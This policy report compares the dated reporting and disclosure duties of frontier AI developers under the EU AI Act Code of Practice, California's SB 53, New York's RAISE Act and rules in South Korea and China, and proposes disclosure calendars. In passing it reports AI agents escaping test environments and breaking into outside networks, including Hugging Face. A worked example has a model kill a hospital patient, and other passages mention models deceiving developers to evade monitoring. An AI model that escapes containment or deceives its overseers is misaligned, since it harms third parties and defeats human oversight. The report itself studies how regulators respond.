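Suppose a firm learns on 1 March 2027 that its next model will cross the threshold, and notifies the Commission on the last possible day, 15 March. The framework would then be due four weeks later, on 12 April, but if the firm wants to release the model on 20 April, it needs the framework by 6 April. The model report is due on 20 April and the first update by 20 October. The firm can skip the update if the model hasn't changed, or if the firm will release a more capable one within a month.

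Of these dates, only the two weeks for notification come from the Act itself. The Act requires developers to assess and reduce risks, protect their models and report serious incidents "without undue delay". Signatories can use the Code to show that they do this. Everybody else must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", according to the text of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A signatory that reports a cyberattack on the sixth day instead of the fifth has therefore broken the Code but not necessarily the law. It would have to persuade the Commission that six days was still without undue delay. The Code, as reproduced in Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, also states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

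*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories of the Code. xAI, which Soares lists as X, signed only the safety and security chapter, so it accepted the dates above but not those in the transparency chapter, such as the 14 days allowed for answering questions from firms that build on a model. Meta did not sign. It has the same legal duties as the others but no timetable that both it and the Commission have accepted.

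The European Commission's *General FAQ* extends the Act's rules to models that a firm keeps in-house, if it uses them for processes that are essential to a product or service for others or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that only helps the firm's own researchers might not be covered.

In July 2026 the EU changed some of the Act's dates, but not these. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Commission's new powers began. The regulation postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). During the negotiations, Lawfare's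 *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the delay would not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. The Commission began using those powers in August as planned.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the European one. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A laboratory with billions in investment and no sales would have to publish a short report with each release and tell the state about critical accidents, but would not need a safety framework. It could not be fined for missing a deadline, because the penalty clause covers only large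 developers.

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as a milder successor to SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same two thresholds and much of the same wording. New York's governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026), last checked on 24 October, still gives 1 January 2027 as the start date.

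The table below compares the dated duties of a large developer. In the New York column, the information on reporting comes from the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) and the rest comes from its *S. 8828*.

| Duty | California | New York, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Review the safety framework | At least once a year | At least once a year |
| Publish a material change to it, with reasons | Within 30 days | Within 30 days |
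| Publish a transparency report on a new model | At or before release | At or before release |
| Summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the firm sets | Every three months, or on another schedule that the state office accepts |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of establishing it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it |
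| Warn of imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| File a statement of ownership and contacts | No such duty | Before operating in the state, then every two years and at each change of owner |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The two deadlines for reporting incidents differ in when they start as well as in length. California counts from the day the firm "discovers" a critical incident, so a firm that is still investigating might argue that it hasn't discovered one yet. In New York the period also starts once the firm knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, which leaves less room to delay the report by investigating slowly.

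New York also has the better rule on internal use. The New York office has to agree to any schedule other than every three months, while in California a firm could decide that once a year was reasonable and notify the state in writing. This difference matters most for firms that use their strongest models only internally. Even a limited launch triggers a public report in both states, because "deploy" covers making a model available to any third party for use, unless the purpose is mainly to develop or evaluate the model.

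SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own published framework, and each failure can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. This clause has no date, but it changes more for a firm than any other in the act. It turns a promise made under the Seoul commitments of 2024 into a legal duty, and New York's act contains the same rule. A firm can still write a modest framework or weaken its existing one. It has 30 days after making a change to publish it, so the public might learn about a weaker rule a month after the firm starts applying it.

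SB 53 also sets deadlines for handling reports inside the firm. Employees who work on critical safety risks can report dangers anonymously. The firm must give the employee monthly updates and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, excluding any director accused in a report.

New York's fine for failing to file the ownership statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest firm it applies to. The ban on operating without a statement should be a stronger deterrent. In Europe, ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* puts the maximum fine for intentional or negligent violations at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of $30 billion would risk a fine of up to $900 million.

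### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, be able to monitor and respond to accidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The highest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. The law is therefore close to a voluntary commitment for a frontier developer, although the ministry can also order a firm to correct a violation.

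China regulates services and networks, whatever the size of the training run. A firm that opens a chatbot to the public must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm within ten working days of starting the service. Since 1 November 2025, network operators have had to report cybersecurity incidents above a certain severity within four hours, or within one hour if critical information infrastructure is affected. These deadlines are much shorter than the European or American ones. But they are triggered only when a network fails or is breached, so they would not cover a model that deceives its developer without harming a network.

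### One incident, several deadlines

Company X, a hypothetical developer, meets every threshold above and offers its model in the EU, California and New York. At 09:00 on Monday 1 March 2027, its engineers discover that a model has escaped from a test environment, broken into a European hospital group's network and shut down the group's systems. One patient has died as a result, and others are still in danger.

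| Due by | Under | What | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March, 09:00 | California and New York | Warning of imminent danger | A suitable authority, such as a police or public safety agency with jurisdiction |
| 3 March | EU Code | First report, if the disruption of critical infrastructure is serious and irreversible | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| 4 March, 09:00 | New York | Incident report | The new AI office in the Department of Financial Services |
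| 6 March | EU Code | First report on a serious cybersecurity breach | As on 3 March |
| 11 March | EU Code | First report on a death | As on 3 March |
| 16 March | California | Incident report | Office of Emergency Services |
| Every four weeks after the first EU report | EU Code | Progress report, until the incident is resolved | As on 3 March |
| 60 days after the incident is resolved | EU Code | Final report, with an analysis of the causes | As on 3 March |

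Company X could cover all three European categories with a single report by 3 March. It might be able to argue for a later date, because the two-day limit applies only to "irreversible" disruption. If the hospital could restore its systems from backups, the firm might claim the five days allowed for a cybersecurity breach. A fourth category allows 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

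Firms have more time to report a death than a power cut, probably because an infrastructure failure can spread while authorities wait, and a fast report lets them contain it. All the European deadlines run from the moment the firm becomes aware that its model was involved, and they also apply when the firm only considers this reasonably likely.

If Company X also ran a service in China and the model had disrupted the network there, a report to the Chinese authorities could be due by 13:00 on the first day. South Korea's act would require the firm to have a system for handling the incident.

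The European deadline for a cybersecurity breach applies even if nobody is killed or hurt, but the American ones might not. Both states count a loss of control or the theft of model weights only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts when it results from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring can also count without any injury, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and does not happen in a test designed to provoke it. A break-in at a hospital that caused only inconvenience and a few million dollars of damage would probably not qualify in either state.

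The biggest weakness of the American incident rules is that the 15-day and 72-hour deadlines usually start after somebody has been hurt, although authorities could learn most from cases in which nobody was hurt.

### The first months of enforcement

Incidents tested the European rules almost at once. In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, while looking for the answers to a test. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed break-ins by three Claude models. A misconfiguration had left their test environments connected to the internet. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes both cases. Both look like cybersecurity breaches that a signatory should report within five days, but reports to the AI Office are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the firms met the deadline.

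Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to demand information, run its own tests on a model, require a firm to reduce risks, fine the firm, or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and will use the stronger powers where these are not enough.

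The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that same month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) gives 29 August. Unless the AI Office sent the requests in batches, the earlier date is probably right, because Mätzler, a lawyer for model developers, saw the supervision at first hand.

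One group of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise, reported in September that several firms had received formal requests after models escaped from their test environments. These may be the same requests. A Commission spokesman said it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control. The Commission is also building secure facilities to test such models itself.

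The other group of letters went to more than 30 firms that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in the dialogues. The duty to publish had applied for a year, so this is the clearest sign so far of how firms treat a legal deadline when nobody can yet punish them for missing it. Some of the firms may have a defence, because the Act gives them until 2 August 2027 to comply for models released before 2 August 2025. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Developers would be unwise to treat a reply as optional, because the Act allows fines for failing to answer such a request or for giving misleading information.

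The Commission has not yet announced a fine or a formal finding of a breach against a frontier developer. Opinions differ on whether it should move faster. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter risk management, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Edwin Weijdema of the software firm Veeam expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine. The Commission also faces political pressure to hold back. After it fined Google €890 million under a different law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation.

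Staff numbers may also limit the pace of enforcement. The enforcement team that the EU presented on 31 July has 38 people, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had asked for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit alone, though the two figures may not count the same posts. The Commission can also learn of breaches from insiders, through an anonymous channel, and from firms that build on a developer's model. Its complaint form for the general public does not cover model developers' duties.

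In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI firms, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the firm treated as a high cybersecurity risk, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. A law that requires firms to follow their own documents will produce more such disputes, and it gives firms a reason to write vaguely. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so the Midas Project could not take the question to court itself.

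### Bills in Congress

No federal law sets comparable deadlines, but by early December 2026 members of Congress had proposed three bills, which "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) compares. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and all would leave stricter state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, in its revised form, contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, not just report by a set date. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI firms and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months. The California and New York laws already allow each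 state to accept compliance with a federal reporting duty in place of its own incident rules, if the federal duty is at least as strict.

### Owners of compute and less-resourced countries

Owning chips does not by itself make a firm subject to any of the European, Californian or New York duties described here. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, and New York uses the same words. The European rules apply to the "provider" of a model. The AI Act does affect data centres indirectly, because the developer must protect the physical infrastructure of its model. A developer that rents its chips would have to arrange this protection through its contract with the cloud company, but the cloud company itself has no duties to the AI Office under these rules.

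The United States once went further with President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required firms that acquired or possessed very large computing clusters to report their existence, location and total computing power to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the reporting had become routine. Export controls still restrict who may buy advanced chips in order to keep them from rivals, but they do not make public who holds how many.

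The laws also contain no duty towards less-resourced countries. Their governments can read the frameworks and transparency reports that firms publish in California, which helps, because a regulator in Nairobi could not easily demand them itself. These governments have much weaker access to incident reports. If a model caused 60 deaths in Kenya, SB 53 would probably count this as a critical safety incident, since its definition has no geographical limit, but the report would go to an emergency office in California. The law allows that office to share reports with the federal government and state bodies, but does not mention foreign governments. New York's office may pass reports to "other governmental entities", which could perhaps include Kenya's. The only direct route to a foreign government is the 24-hour warning to an authority with jurisdiction, which applies only while people are in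 immediate danger.

SB 53 provides for a group of experts to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access to compute for researchers and others, and to report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. This duty falls on the state, not on the firms that own the chips, and takes effect only if California funds it.

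## What should firms disclose, to whom and by when?

Most of the information that AI firms have promised or now owe is due when they release a model or after an accident. Outsiders who want to prepare for a new model, or to judge how a firm uses one privately, need some of it earlier. Six kinds of information are useful:

| Information | What an outsider can judge with it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
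| Planned training dates and compute | Whether a stronger model is coming, and when testers must be ready | Plans change |
| Data sources | Whether the firm had a right to the data, and which languages and dangerous subjects the model has probably learned | Reveals little about how well the model learned them |
| Test results | What the model can do and how often its safeguards fail | The firm usually chooses the tests |
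| Models used only inside the firm | Whether the strongest models already do sensitive work, and who supervises them | Outsiders cannot observe the use |
| Incidents | Which dangers have already caused harm | Depends on what counts as an incident |
| Use by country and language | Who relies on the model, and whether the tests cover those people | Figures for small countries may identify customers |

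Incident counts depend heavily on how an incident is defined. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, while the OECD has recently counted more than 300 a month. At that rate, the OECD's annual count would be about ten times as high. Both lists rely heavily on news reports, so they probably miss incidents in places with few journalists.

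### Before and during training

At the Seoul summit in 2024, firms promised to be open with the public unless this would increase risk or reveal business secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. They promised to still share the withheld details with "trusted actors", such as their home governments. This is a simple form of tiered access, in which everybody gets a summary and a few trusted bodies get the rest.

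Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, applies this principle to eight items that a developer could share before a large training run:

| Item | Why a government would want it | Should the public get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Testers can reserve staff, and schools and job centres can prepare | Undecided, because rivals could adjust their own launches |
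| Expected compute | It shows whether the model will cross a legal threshold | Undecided, because it hints at costs |
| Description of the data | Biological sequences, for example, suggest dangerous abilities | Undecided, because good data is a competitive advantage |
| Expected capabilities and risks | It gives warning before a model reaches a risk threshold | Undecided, because it hints at performance |
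| Monitoring during training | Training can produce surprises | Yes, without details that expose weak points |
| Location, owner, size and energy source of the cluster | It shows who is responsible and that no run is secret | Yes, unless publication would increase risk |
| Security measures | The firm may need help against spies | Only a statement that they are sufficient |
| Internal and outside testers, with their resources and time | It shows whether the testing will be serious | Yes |

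For the first four items, Belfield asks only that somebody weigh the commercial cost against the benefit to society. That is reasonable in a discussion paper but too vague for a commitment, because a firm that makes this judgment itself will often choose secrecy. A workable compromise would be for firms to give these items to a government before training and publish them about a year later.

A government can also check the items against each other. Suppose a firm reports that it will run 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 92 days, or 7.9 million seconds. Each chip can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. If the firm achieves 40% of that, which is realistic for a large run, the total is

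100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.9 million ≈ 3.2 × 10^26 operations.

If the firm had announced only 10^26 operations, the government should ask what the chips would be doing for the other two-thirds of the time. Belfield suggests extending the comparison to dataset size and expected capabilities, using scaling laws, which link a model's performance to the compute and data used to train it.

Belfield also argues that early disclosure is a small burden because firms already have all this information. This is convincing for dates, chips and testers, but less so for expected capabilities, because a firm may have only a rough guess before training and may prefer not to put it in writing for a regulator.

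### Models that a firm uses itself

A developer's staff may use a model for months before customers do. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes 15 questions about models that do "privileged tasks" inside the firm, such as AI research, generating training data, testing other models and maintaining the firm's training systems. The questions cover such a model even if customers can use it too. This is sensible, because a public model that also edits its developer's training code poses a risk that no customer can see.

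If 15 questions are too many, Charnock and colleagues would start with these four:

- Which worrying behaviours does the firm look for, and what will it do if it finds them?
- How do the abilities of the internal models differ from those of the public ones?
- What safeguards are in place?
- What share of the changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The last question is probably the most valuable because its answer includes a number that outsiders can track over time. If the share fell from 90% to 40% within a year, they would know that the firm had handed much of the work to its models, regardless of what it had promised in its safety framework.

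The report would be due after any significant change in how the firm uses such models, and at least every 90 days. A change could count as significant if it undermines the firm's safety case, its written argument that the current use is safe enough. The 90-day limit matters because the firm decides whether a change is significant. Firms could instead add a chapter to the model report at each release. This would be less work, but the chapter might leave out internal uses unrelated to the released model.

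Some answers should stay confidential. If one developer announced that it had moved half its compute to automated AI research, its competitors might rush to do the same. Charnock and colleagues would give such figures to regulators or to outside evaluators under a confidentiality agreement. Firms can evidently publish other details, since Anthropic has already revealed that it tested Mythos Preview's alignment for 24 hours before wide internal use, and that the model made its staff about four times as productive on average.

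### What firms disclose now

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most thorough measure of what firms currently disclose. A foundation model is a large model that others can adapt or build into products. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 firms on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover data, compute and other inputs, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use the model and the effects of that use.

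The researchers contacted 23 firms. Seven wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public sources, with some help from an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed in 89.4% of cases. The firms could then object or add information, which raised the average score by almost ten points. Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined to take part. One unnamed firm that declined argued that this sort of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, but the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

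The average was 40.69 points. IBM scored 95, the highest in the history of the index, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. These are the results for the five big frontier developers, with the percentage of available points they earned on data, compute and usage:

| Firm | Total | How it acquired its data | What the data contains | Compute | Usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
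| Google | 41 | 33% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 8% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Meta | 31 | 33% | 20% | 22% | 0% |
| xAI | 14 | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 firms | 41 | 31% | 15% | 26% | 25% |

(One passage in the study gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only the totals in the table produce the published average.)

The overall averages make the biggest developers look more open than they are. IBM and Writer earned every point on compute, which raised the average to 26%. The five frontier developers averaged 9%, and none disclosed how much compute the final training run used.

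The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell 17 points in 2025. Part of the drop comes from changes in the index. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers deliberately made several of the others stricter. The list of firms also changed. Cases where firms stopped disclosing specific information are better evidence that they became less open. OpenAI named Microsoft as its compute provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing its training compute and energy use. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted firms that agreed to write a report fell from 74% to 30%. Firms probably did become less open, but perhaps by much less than the 17-point drop suggests.

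The scores are also old, covering models that were current in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, before the European duties for model developers applied. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still described the index as in its third edition in October 2026. Wan and colleagues expected the European duty to publish a summary of training data to raise scores in the next edition. That would be a useful test of whether a legal duty improves disclosure more than a ranking does.

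A firm earns a point on the index for disclosing something, even if the disclosure is of little use. Twelve of the 13 firms published tests of what their models can do, but only two published the code and prompts needed to repeat them. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so nobody can tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorized answers. Only four published the results of risk tests at release.

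### Disclosure for investors

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include large technology firms, published a draft of its *AI Disclosure Recommendations* in July 2026. The draft recommends that firms make ten disclosures in their financial and sustainability reports, covering governance, strategy, the management of impacts and risks, and metrics and targets. It proposes no new duties or dates, so the timing would follow the existing reporting calendar, which is annual for most of these reports.

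The main test for what to disclose is materiality. Information is material if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to change a reader's decision. Financial materiality concerns investors and lenders, and impact materiality concerns people who want to know how a firm affects society or the environment. Suggested questions include what percentage of revenue comes from high-risk uses of AI, who pays under the firm's contracts if a model causes damage, and whether executives face penalties when the firm breaks its own AI commitments.

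This approach has a big advantage over rules for developers because it applies to any company. Oracle and CoreWeave would report on AI even if they never trained a frontier model. But materiality can leave out what a safety tester needs. A training run that would be an enormous expense for a start-up may be a minor item in Google's accounts, and a chatbot that gives bad medical advice in Hausa will barely affect a share price. The chatbot could still have a material impact, but the firm would then disclose it in a sustainability report, which is voluntary in many countries.

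Partnership on AI recognises that no single report suits everyone. It rates filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a primary source for investors but of limited use to safety researchers, and it rates incident reports the opposite way. So an annual report could supplement the disclosures about a training run but not replace them.

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, expect more from investors. If firms disclosed standard figures, including quarterly compute spending on safety work, insurers and shareholders could put a price on risk. The paper values an investment as

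risk-adjusted value = E(X) − λσ(X),

where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the spread of possible returns, and λ is the investor's aversion to risk. Poor information distorts λ, but in this model it can make investors either too timid or too bold. The model therefore cannot predict whether more disclosure would move money towards or away from a risky developer. It also counts only the investor's own gains and losses, unless somebody adds the harm to others.

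### A calendar for one training run

Suppose Company X plans to train a model with 3.2 × 10^26 operations from 1 June to 31 August 2027. Its staff will start using the model on 15 September, and customers will get it on 1 December. The calendar combines the items from Belfield and from Charnock and colleagues with deadlines invented for this example. The "testing body" is the home government's AI safety institute or its equivalent.

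| Due | Item | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 2 May 2027, 30 days before training | Planned dates, compute, cluster, data, expected capabilities and security measures | Testing body |
| 2 May 2027 | Names of the outside testers and the weeks they will have, with a statement that security is sufficient | Public |
| Within five days after the event | Any result during training that reaches a risk threshold, or compute 25% above plan | Testing body |
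| 14 September 2027, two weeks after training | Actual dates and compute, first test results | Testing body and outside testers |
| 15 September 2027, then at least every 90 days | Internal uses, safeguards, and the share of changes that humans review | Testing body, with a summary for the public |
| 1 December 2027, at release | Model report with test results by language and a summary of the data | Public, with a full version for the testing body |
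| 1 June 2028, a year after training began | The notice of May 2027 without the security details, and the actual compute | Public |
| 1 June and 1 December 2028 | Use and incidents by country and language | Public, with details for the regulator of each country |
| 1 December 2028, a year after release | Comparison of the expected capabilities and risks with what happened | Public |
| Within the legal time limits | Serious incidents | Regulators, including those where the harm occurred |

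This adds up to 13 documents in 19 months, plus any reports on incidents or surprises. Most would be short, and the model report would be by far the longest.

The delayed notice becomes public a year after training begins, even if Company X never releases the model. The delay protects the company because training runs grow so fast that rivals can learn much less about the current competition from a year-old figure.

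The comparison due on 1 December 2028 would take almost no work to produce and could be the most instructive item for the public. A company that expected a harmless model and got a dangerous one has shown that its forecasts need a wide margin of error. After two or three models, outsiders would have a track record for judging the company's forecasts.

The start of training is the weak point because developers often continue training an existing model, so Company X could claim that its new model was only an update. The commitment should therefore cover any run expected to bring a model's total above the threshold, including one that builds on an earlier model.

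### Trade secrets, attackers and paperwork

In its submission to the index, Google argued that the number of operations, combined with the number of parameters and a summary of the data, could reveal its approach to competitors. A common rule of thumb supports this argument. It says that training compute equals six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the pieces of words on which a model trains. If Company X published 3.2 × 10^26 operations and 35 trillion tokens, anyone could work out that its model uses about 1.5 trillion parameters at a time. A government could use this calculation to check the firm's figures, but a rival could also use it to help copy the firm's design, which is a good reason to give exact figures to the government first and only a range to the public.

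IBM's perfect score on inputs is weak evidence that firms have nothing to fear from openness. IBM estimated the total cost of its model at $10 million, a tiny sum by frontier standards, so its secrets are worth less. Tomei and colleagues compare AI developers to drug companies, which disclose how they run their trials and which milestones they have reached while keeping an advantage in the drug itself. The comparison is limited because a patent protects a published drug formula, whereas AI developers mostly protect their training methods by keeping them secret.

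Delaying disclosure works for secrets that lose their value, such as launch dates, but it works badly for data sources because an author can still sue a year later. Belfield mentions the allegation that firms hide their datasets to conceal copyrighted material, and Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. Firms will therefore resist disclosing their data sources however long the delay. The public has less reason to respect a firm's wish to avoid lawsuits than its wish to protect a real trade secret.

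Some disclosures would help attackers more than others. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a firm can usually describe safely how it trains a model to behave well, but that a thief or a misaligned model could use a description of the particular monitors that catch bad behaviour. The location of a cluster is less sensitive than it may seem, because Belfield points out that a one-gigawatt site is difficult to hide and that satellite images can show its power supply. Eight of the 13 firms on the index described how they protect their model weights, including Google and Anthropic, which cite security as a reason to withhold other information.

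Tiered access also moves some of the risk to the government, because an office that keeps every frontier developer's security plans would be an attractive target for spies. Officials could instead read the most sensitive documents at the firm's premises and take no copies.

The complaint about paperwork is harder to dismiss, since firms already publish long documents that leave out basic facts. Standard forms help. Firms' replies became more specific and easier to compare when Wan and colleagues first gave them sample answers. Partnership on AI advises companies to omit immaterial details because long reports can bury important ones. Charnock and colleagues propose letting firms file a brief confirmation when little has changed.

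A standard form can still contain false or flattering answers. Tomei and colleagues warn of "safety washing", comparing it to investment funds that look green because nobody agrees on the measurements. Publication can also discourage a firm from looking for its own failings, since it would have to publish what it found. Confidential reports make this less likely, but the public has to trust whoever reads them, and somebody still has to check the answers against the firm's records.

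### What a regulator in a less-resourced country lacks

When disclosure has two tiers, the developer's home government gets the confidential version and a Kenyan regulator gets the same summary as everyone else. That summary rarely covers what the regulator would want to know.

The first gap is in usage data, which includes figures by country. Six of the 13 firms on the index, including Google and Meta, earned no points for it. The statistics firms promised at New Delhi may narrow this gap. The second gap concerns language. The scores imply that at most two firms, IBM and perhaps Writer, disclosed which languages their training data contained and in what proportions. Kenya's regulator would also need test results in Swahili, a list of incidents in Kenya, and confirmation that the safeguards there are the same as in Europe.

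Open-weight models fill only part of the gap, because a regulator with enough chips and staff can download and test one but cannot see what data it was trained on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the full description of training data required by the standard definition of open-source AI. Such disclosure is possible, since a public consortium in Switzerland has released a model together with its data and training code.

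A two-page country sheet would cover most of these needs at modest cost. For every country with more than, say, 100,000 monthly users, the developer would publish it at release and update it every six months:

- monthly users, rounded, and the main languages they use;
- safety test results in those languages, or a plain statement that the firm has not tested them;
- serious incidents in the country;
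- differences from the rules and safeguards that apply elsewhere;
- a named contact who must answer the regulator's questions within 30 days.

Smaller countries could ask firms for a sheet of figures. Their regulators could also receive details of local incidents if they signed a confidentiality agreement. They would not need the security plans of a data centre in Texas, so the extra risk of leaks would be small. A greater concern is that some governments might use the figures against their own citizens. The sheet should therefore omit what people ask the model and any breakdown fine enough to identify a minority or a group of dissidents.

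Even a good sheet is useless if nobody has the authority to act on it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses a country's disclosure system partly by whether it has a law, official guidance or a template, and an authority that has supervised disclosure since 2024. It also counts reports and safety commitments from domestic firms, which puts a country with no AI developers at a disadvantage whatever its government does. The template is the easiest part to borrow. If African regulators agreed on one form, developers could fill in that form instead of more than fifty, and a regulator with three employees could compare the answers it receives with those its neighbours receive.

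## Which risk-management steps can be tied to a date?

A firm can put a date on most steps of risk management, but the decision to hold back a dangerous model needs a condition instead. Under such a condition, if a test shows that a model can do X, the firm must have safeguard Y in place before it continues training or releases the model. In 2023, Anthropic became the first developer to publish such conditions. In February 2026 it dropped its general promise to pause, and it now relies mostly on dated goals and regular reports.

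### Six steps and their clocks

| Step | What the firm does | Clock that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Lists the ways a model could cause severe harm | A yearly review, and another after any serious incident |
| Test | Measures whether the model could cause these harms | Set points during training, before internal use and before release, plus a maximum interval for models in use |
| Set a limit | Decides which results would be unacceptable without stronger safeguards | Before training starts |
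| Apply safeguards | Blocks dangerous answers, restricts access, protects the weights | Before the model goes further, with calendar dates for projects that take months |
| Decide | Approves or refuses further training, internal use or release | A set number of days after the test results |
| Review | Checks whether the risks or safeguards have changed | Every three to six months, and after major changes |

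The limit comes third in the cycle but has the earliest deadline, because a firm that has already seen the results can set the limit just above them.

The right timing also depends on the type of harm. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2026) recommend fast response for harms that are frequent and spread quickly, and long-term monitoring for those that build up slowly. For harms that are widespread and hard to reverse, they recommend tests before deployment, limits set in advance, and a way to shut the system down. If-then commitments are meant for this last group of harms.

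### How an if-then commitment works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in the version that applied until February 2026, required a package of safeguards called ASL-3 if a model could significantly help somebody with a basic technical education make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The safeguards included filters against dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the model's weights. If the package wasn't ready, Anthropic could use a temporary measure that gave the same level of assurance. If that failed too, Anthropic would replace the model with a less capable one, and it would not train models of similar or greater ability until the security was in place.

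A commitment like this sets the order of events but no dates. A drafter could add two deadlines. The first would limit the time between a worrying test result and a decision on whether the model has crossed the threshold, since a firm could otherwise keep testing while people use the model. The second would limit how long a released model may stay available without the required safeguards, where Anthropic promised only to act "promptly".

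Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later led Anthropic's rewrite, explains its purpose in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026): a firm that has said it is unsafe to train a model without certain safeguards will try hard to have them ready, if only to avoid embarrassment. Some evidence suggests this worked. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to build better filters, which it switched on with the rest of its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. This is the company's own assessment, but the filters exist, and other developers have since built similar ones.

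### What the frameworks share, and where they differ

METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve published safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve include deployment safeguards, some form of oversight and an update procedure. Eleven cover the security of model weights, and nine define capability thresholds. Nine include conditions for halting deployment and eight include conditions for halting development, but only six have both (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft), and Cohere has neither.

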